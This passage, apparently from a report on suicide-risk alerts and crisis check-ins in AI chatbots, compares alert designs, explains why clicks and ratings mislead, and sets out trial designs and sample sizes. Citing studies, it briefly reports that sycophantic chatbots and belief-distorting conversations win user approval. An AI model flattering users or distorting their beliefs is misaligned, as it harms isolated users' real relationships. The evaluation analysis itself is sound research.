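It is much less clear that an alert would have saved her. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and a woman who was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her might not have signed up. She might also have told ChatGPT nothing if she had known it could tell her parents. They would then have had no more warning than they did, unless she had talked to somebody else instead. One death can't show whether people who stop confiding in a chatbot more often turn to somebody else or tell nobody. But the people around her could not act on what they didn't know, and that makes most objections to alerts look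 weaker.

Her case supports making the offer early and to everyone, so that choosing a contact isn't a confession. It also supports a handoff, in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a helpline worker if the user agrees. A handoff brings in a trained person without telling the family, and the user doesn't have to look up a number or start over. However, some people in Rottenberg's position would not agree to it.

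### Who agreed, who looks and who finds out

The systems differ more in what surrounds the alert than in how they detect risk:

| System | Who agreed | Who checks the flag | What the other person learns | If the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | The user and the contact | Trained reviewers | That suicide came up, with no transcript | The message has already warned that it may be wrong |
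| Parental alert | The parent and teenager, when linking accounts | Trained reviewers | What OpenAI thinks the parent needs to know | The family has to sort it out |
| Samaritans Radar | Only the follower | Nobody | The tweet itself | The writer may never find out |
| Facebook | Nobody individually | Facebook employees | Enough for emergency services to find the person | Police may already be at the door |
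| School software | The school district | School officials, and sometimes police | What the student wrote | The student has to explain it, sometimes under arrest |

Radar closed within months, while school monitoring, which students can't refuse, spread to thousands of districts, so consent doesn't explain which of the two lasted. Radar's users could leave Twitter or complain in public, but a 14-year-old can't easily give up a school laptop or protest publicly. A company therefore shouldn't treat a lack of protest as permission.

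Consent also matters because an adult who has picked the contact has probably ruled out people who would make things worse, and the contact has had time to think about the role. The alert also surprises both of them less. For adults, these are good reasons to require prior agreement before any alert to a friend or relative. A company could make a narrow exception for alerting emergency services when someone is about to die and no gentler option is left. The case for this exception is uncertain, and users should be told about it in advance.

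Human review seems worth its cost in every design, because without it Radar emailed people about tweets that nobody had checked. Some false alerts will still get through, so companies need a plan for what to do after one.

OpenAI's sample message warns the contact that it may not reflect how the user feels now. That warning is honest, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who has just read the word "suicide". The documents cited here describe no follow-up if the alert proves mistaken. A company could show the user exactly what it sent and when, so that they don't have to guess what the contact knows. It could also offer to send a correction in words the user has approved. The correction could say only that the user believes the alert was a mistake and that they would be glad to talk about it. It shouldn't declare the user safe, because the company can't know that, and a person in danger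 might request a correction to keep the contact away.

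## Testing whether a check-in helps

A company can count the alerts it sent and the corrections that followed, but neither number shows whether anyone is better off. Most of the data a chatbot logs automatically has the same limitation.

### Why the easy measures mislead

A user who dismisses a card may have saved the number first, so a dismissal is not necessarily a failure. Clicks, meanwhile, can overstate success. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) report in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* that an advertisement for the US suicide hotline appeared 16,505 times beside Google searches for suicide-related terms. It drew 664 clicks, which led to 101 calls. A company that counted each click as a success would have claimed more than six times as many successes as there were calls.

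The definition of success can also change between campaigns. In a later Australian campaign, Onie and colleagues counted any of three actions as a success: downloading a file, spending over two minutes on the website, or clicking to call a support service. About 23% of clicks led to a success, compared with 15% in the American campaign, but the two figures measure different things.

Satisfaction ratings are also an unreliable measure of whether a check-in helps. In the Koko trial, about three-quarters of the people who answered the follow-up rated the bot's help as good. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between the two groups, although one group reported using crisis services more, so ratings alone would not have shown the effect.

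People can also like something that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants given a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral or challenging one, but people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Neither study was about crises, but a check-in that pleases users could also make someone who is already isolated less satisfied with those interactions.

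You can't tell from a chat log whether a user who left called a relative or gave up. In a study by Ajmani and colleagues, 16% of the people who described using AI in a crisis simply went to sleep afterward. The researchers consider this less desirable than seeking support, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

Continued use of a chatbot is just as ambiguous. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied Sona, a mental health chatbot whose clinicians contact users who show signs of suicide risk. The clinicians couldn't reach 56 of the people flagged in April 2026, and 48 of them later talked to the chatbot again. Glasner and colleagues warn that this did not establish that they were safe.

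### Measures closer to the goal

Better measures take more work, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | Ask whether the user talked to anyone, and count completed handoffs | Some people will count opening a link |
| Distress hours and days later | Send everyone in the trial the same short question | The most distressed may not answer |
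| Willingness to disclose later | Ask whether they would tell the chatbot again | People who have lost trust may not answer honestly |
| False-alarm complaints | Put a "this isn't about me" button on the card | Someone at risk may press it |
| Missed cases | Have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations | Small samples will usually contain none |
| Differences between groups and languages | Report every other measure separately for each | Results for small groups are unstable |

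The result can change depending on how a study counts people who don't reply. Among those who replied to Koko's follow-up, 48.9% of the group that got the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group. If we assume nobody who failed to reply had used one, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. Neither pair is likely to be exactly right, so a developer should report both.

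People who don't respond may also be the ones at greatest risk. Sona's clinicians completed 71 risk assessments with people flagged in July 2026, and only one found current suicidal thoughts. The clinicians had already tried to reach this person by phone, email and text after an earlier alert, without success. A month later, another alert led to a text exchange in which the person described concrete plans. A report limited to people reached the first time would have left out the most serious case in the study.

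Missed cases take a lot of work to find. In the earlier example of a million users, 150 of the nearly 989,000 people the detector did not flag were at risk. Clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 unflagged users to find one of them. A company can reduce the work by reading more of the conversations that its detector almost flagged, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the total number of missed cases.

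Averages can hide groups with greater need. In Sona's April group, 27% of people with no more than a high school education reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, compared with 6% of those with postgraduate education. The 27% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 48 people.

Tests of check-ins are hard to carry over from one language to another. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, notes that crisis resources and indirect expressions of distress differ between Mexican Spanish and English. Translating an English test won't capture those differences. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) varied the nationality and language of simulated patients with depression and found that the Bengali and Hindi conversations conveyed the intended severity less reliably than the English ones. A chatbot's poor result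 on such a test in Hindi may therefore be due to a flaw in the test.

### What each kind of test can show

Scripted benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they can stop too early. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* covers 2,550 scripted conversations run with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, almost always in the first reply, so a test that ended there would have rated them alike.

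The scripted user then refused help up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of older and newer chatbot versions tested, the newer one persisted less, so a good result for one version doesn't show that the next will do as well. But nobody knows how much persistence helps. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about it after the user changed the subject. The script used the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote, and the test left out any safety layers that companies add to their consumer apps.

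Another AI model can play the user and respond to what the chatbot writes, but these simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators too cooperative and not realistically frustrated enough, which inflated the success rates of the AI agents being tested. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in one widely used test, the simulated user can't decline the goal. Both papers concern everyday tasks, but a crisis test whose simulated user never gives up would miss one of the main ways a check-in can fail.

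*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated patients' questionnaire answers, item by item, with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated answers clustered around the severity implied by the prompt, whereas a real person might sleep well and still feel hopeless. Comparing only the total scores would have hidden this fault.

Asking clinicians whether a simulation seems realistic isn't enough to establish that it is. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a suicide-safety test, notes that clinicians may be comparing the conversations with talk therapy, although people are usually more direct with chatbots. Simulation is still valuable for the most dangerous situations, because a company shouldn't first test a chatbot's response to suicide plans on people who have them.

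Expert review is better for judging the reply itself. The clinicians' codebook in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) covers whether a model acknowledges the risk, encourages the user to seek help and names a specific resource. Neither this codebook nor the checklists in DistressBench can show whether a user would follow the advice.

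Surveys reach real users but usually lack a comparison group. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 3% of users of the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Some of those thoughts might have passed anyway, and a survey can't include anyone who died.

Measuring the same people twice doesn't show whether a check-in helped, because people who are at a low point when a study begins often improve without help. In Sona's July group, 83 people who had reported suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm at the start answered again a month later, and 54% of them no longer reported any, but some may have improved anyway.

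In a staged release, a company turns on a check-in for a small share of accounts and watches for problems, such as a sudden rise in complaints, before expanding it. If the company picks the accounts at random and keeps the others for comparison, it also has a randomized trial with little extra work. Koko did this with a tool it already used to test features such as its color palette. A company that starts with volunteers, or with one country, can't separate the effect of the check-in from differences between the users.

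### Randomizing each moment

In a micro-randomized trial, researchers randomize whether a person gets a prompt at each eligible moment, instead of assigning that person to one group for the whole study as in an ordinary randomized trial. They then compare what happens shortly after moments with and without a prompt.

Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, used this design with Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 p.m. each day for 30 days, the app randomly sent each user a standard reminder (30% of the time), a newly written message (30%) or nothing (40%). The 349 users were each followed for all 30 evenings, or 10,470 evenings in total. They opened the app within an hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of those without. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers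 estimated that notifications produced a 3.5-fold increase in the likelihood of opening the app within that hour.

Over the following 24 hours, the difference shrank to about 35% against 28%. Some people had apparently just opened the app earlier than they would have otherwise. One further group got a reminder every day and another got none, and Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in how soon people stopped using the app. But they had recruited only 598 of the 2,000 people they wanted, so they could have missed a real difference.

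The trial measured whether users opened the app, but their drinking diaries were too unreliable to show whether they drank less. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a similar trial that did measure behavior, in people with high blood pressure. Notifications increased use of the app but did not increase physical activity or reduce salt intake in the short term.

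A chatbot company could use this design to compare a question in the reply with a small card, assigning one of them at random whenever a weak flag appears. It is less suitable for measuring effects that build up, such as alert fatigue or lost trust. Someone who disliked a question on Monday may hide their feelings on Tuesday, which would distort Tuesday's result whatever the software assigned. To measure those effects, a company has to give each person the same treatment for weeks.

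### What a trial may withhold

Giving a control group no check-in is hard to justify when someone has just described a plan to die, and state referral laws may forbid it. Researchers can instead compare two forms of help, as the Koko and Dutch helpline trials did. On Koko, people who said they were very likely to use a crisis service skipped the rest of the trial's extra step so that it wouldn't delay them.

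Such a trial shows which form of help is better, but not whether either is better than silence. For weak flags, a company could reasonably test silence too, because asking scored only slightly better than silence in the worked example at a 12% chance of risk, and the values in that example were guesses. The company could ask half of these users and leave the other half with a permanent helpline link. Any clearer sign of danger should end the experiment for that user and trigger the full response.

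Consent is also difficult, because a person in crisis can't be expected to read a form carefully. Koko's users had agreed to research by accepting the app's terms, and Jaroszewski and colleagues left open how much companies should tell users about such experiments. Asking users plainly at sign-up whether they want to take part would be fairer, but fewer would join the trial. In the Drink Less study, 40% of users did not consent. People outside the company should also see the results as they arrive and have the power to stop the trial.

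### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates expected in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

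For a rise in helpline contact from 2% to 3%, the part in square brackets is 0.0487 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives about 3,800 people per group.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Helpline contact rises from 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| The same rise, but only among the 12% of flagged people who are at risk | About 33,000 |
| Suicide attempts fall from 0.5% to 0.4% | About 70,000 |
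| Suicide attempts rise from 0.5% to 0.6% | About 86,000 |

The second row assumes that flagged people who are not at risk never contact a helpline, so false alarms dilute the measured effect. An inaccurate detector therefore makes a check-in harder to test as well as more annoying.

With the detector in the earlier example, ChatGPT would flag about 9 million people a week, enough to fill even the largest of these trials within hours if they all consented. Learning who later attempted suicide would be harder. If only 41% answered a follow-up, as on Koko, a trial measuring suicide attempts would need about 340,000 participants in total. Hospital and death records would be more complete, but OpenAI would have to identify its users to match them to those records, and many people confide in a chatbot because it doesn't know who they are.

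Most trials will therefore have to rely on proxies, which are outcomes that stand in for the one that matters. Contact with a person is a better proxy than a click because it is closer to actual help. The evidence is stronger if users are also less distressed a few days later and just as willing to disclose. The company should choose its main measure before the trial starts so that it can't later pick whichever one happened to improve.

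A trial designed around a proxy also can't establish safety. With 3,800 people per group, a fall in attempts from 0.5% to 0.4% would mean about 19 attempts in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could just as easily hide an increase, so a finding of "no rise in attempts" from a trial of that size is very weak evidence that the check-in is safe.

### No public randomized trial yet

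No randomized field trial of crisis check-ins in a generative AI chatbot appears to have been made public in 2025 or 2026. The Koko trial is the closest randomized precedent, but its data came from 2017 and from an app where people mostly talked to one another.

The Sona study, published in October 2026, is the closest recent work. Clinicians began trying to contact flagged users an average of about 11 minutes after an alert. They reached 31% of the people flagged in April and 42% of those flagged in July, after adding text messages and longer hours. Every user got the same procedure, so the study can't show whether it helped. Most of the 284 July alerts came from a fixed questionnaire, and only 50 came from something a user said to the chatbot.

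In interviews with seven of the July participants, people said they appreciated hearing from a human, but the call surprised even some who remembered the app's warning that it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up with the message "we might call you if we think it's necessary".

### What to ask a developer to show

A reviewer can't simply ask whether a chatbot meets the accepted standard. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, no consensus standards exist for how generative AI should identify a crisis. A reviewer should ask for:

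1. The share of flags that are correct in ordinary use, and an estimate of missed cases that includes conversations the detector did not flag.
2. Tests of whole conversations, including ones where the user refuses help, repeated on the version now in use.
3. A randomized comparison, with a clear account of what each group received and how people consented.
4. The main measure, chosen in advance, and the reason to think it reflects real help.
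5. The number of people who did not answer the follow-up, and how the result changes if none of them got help.
6. Complaints about false alarms, and evidence on whether people still confide in the chatbot after a check-in.
7. Separate results for each language and major group of users, including those with too few people to judge.
8. The smallest increase in harm that the trial could have detected, and the rule for stopping it.
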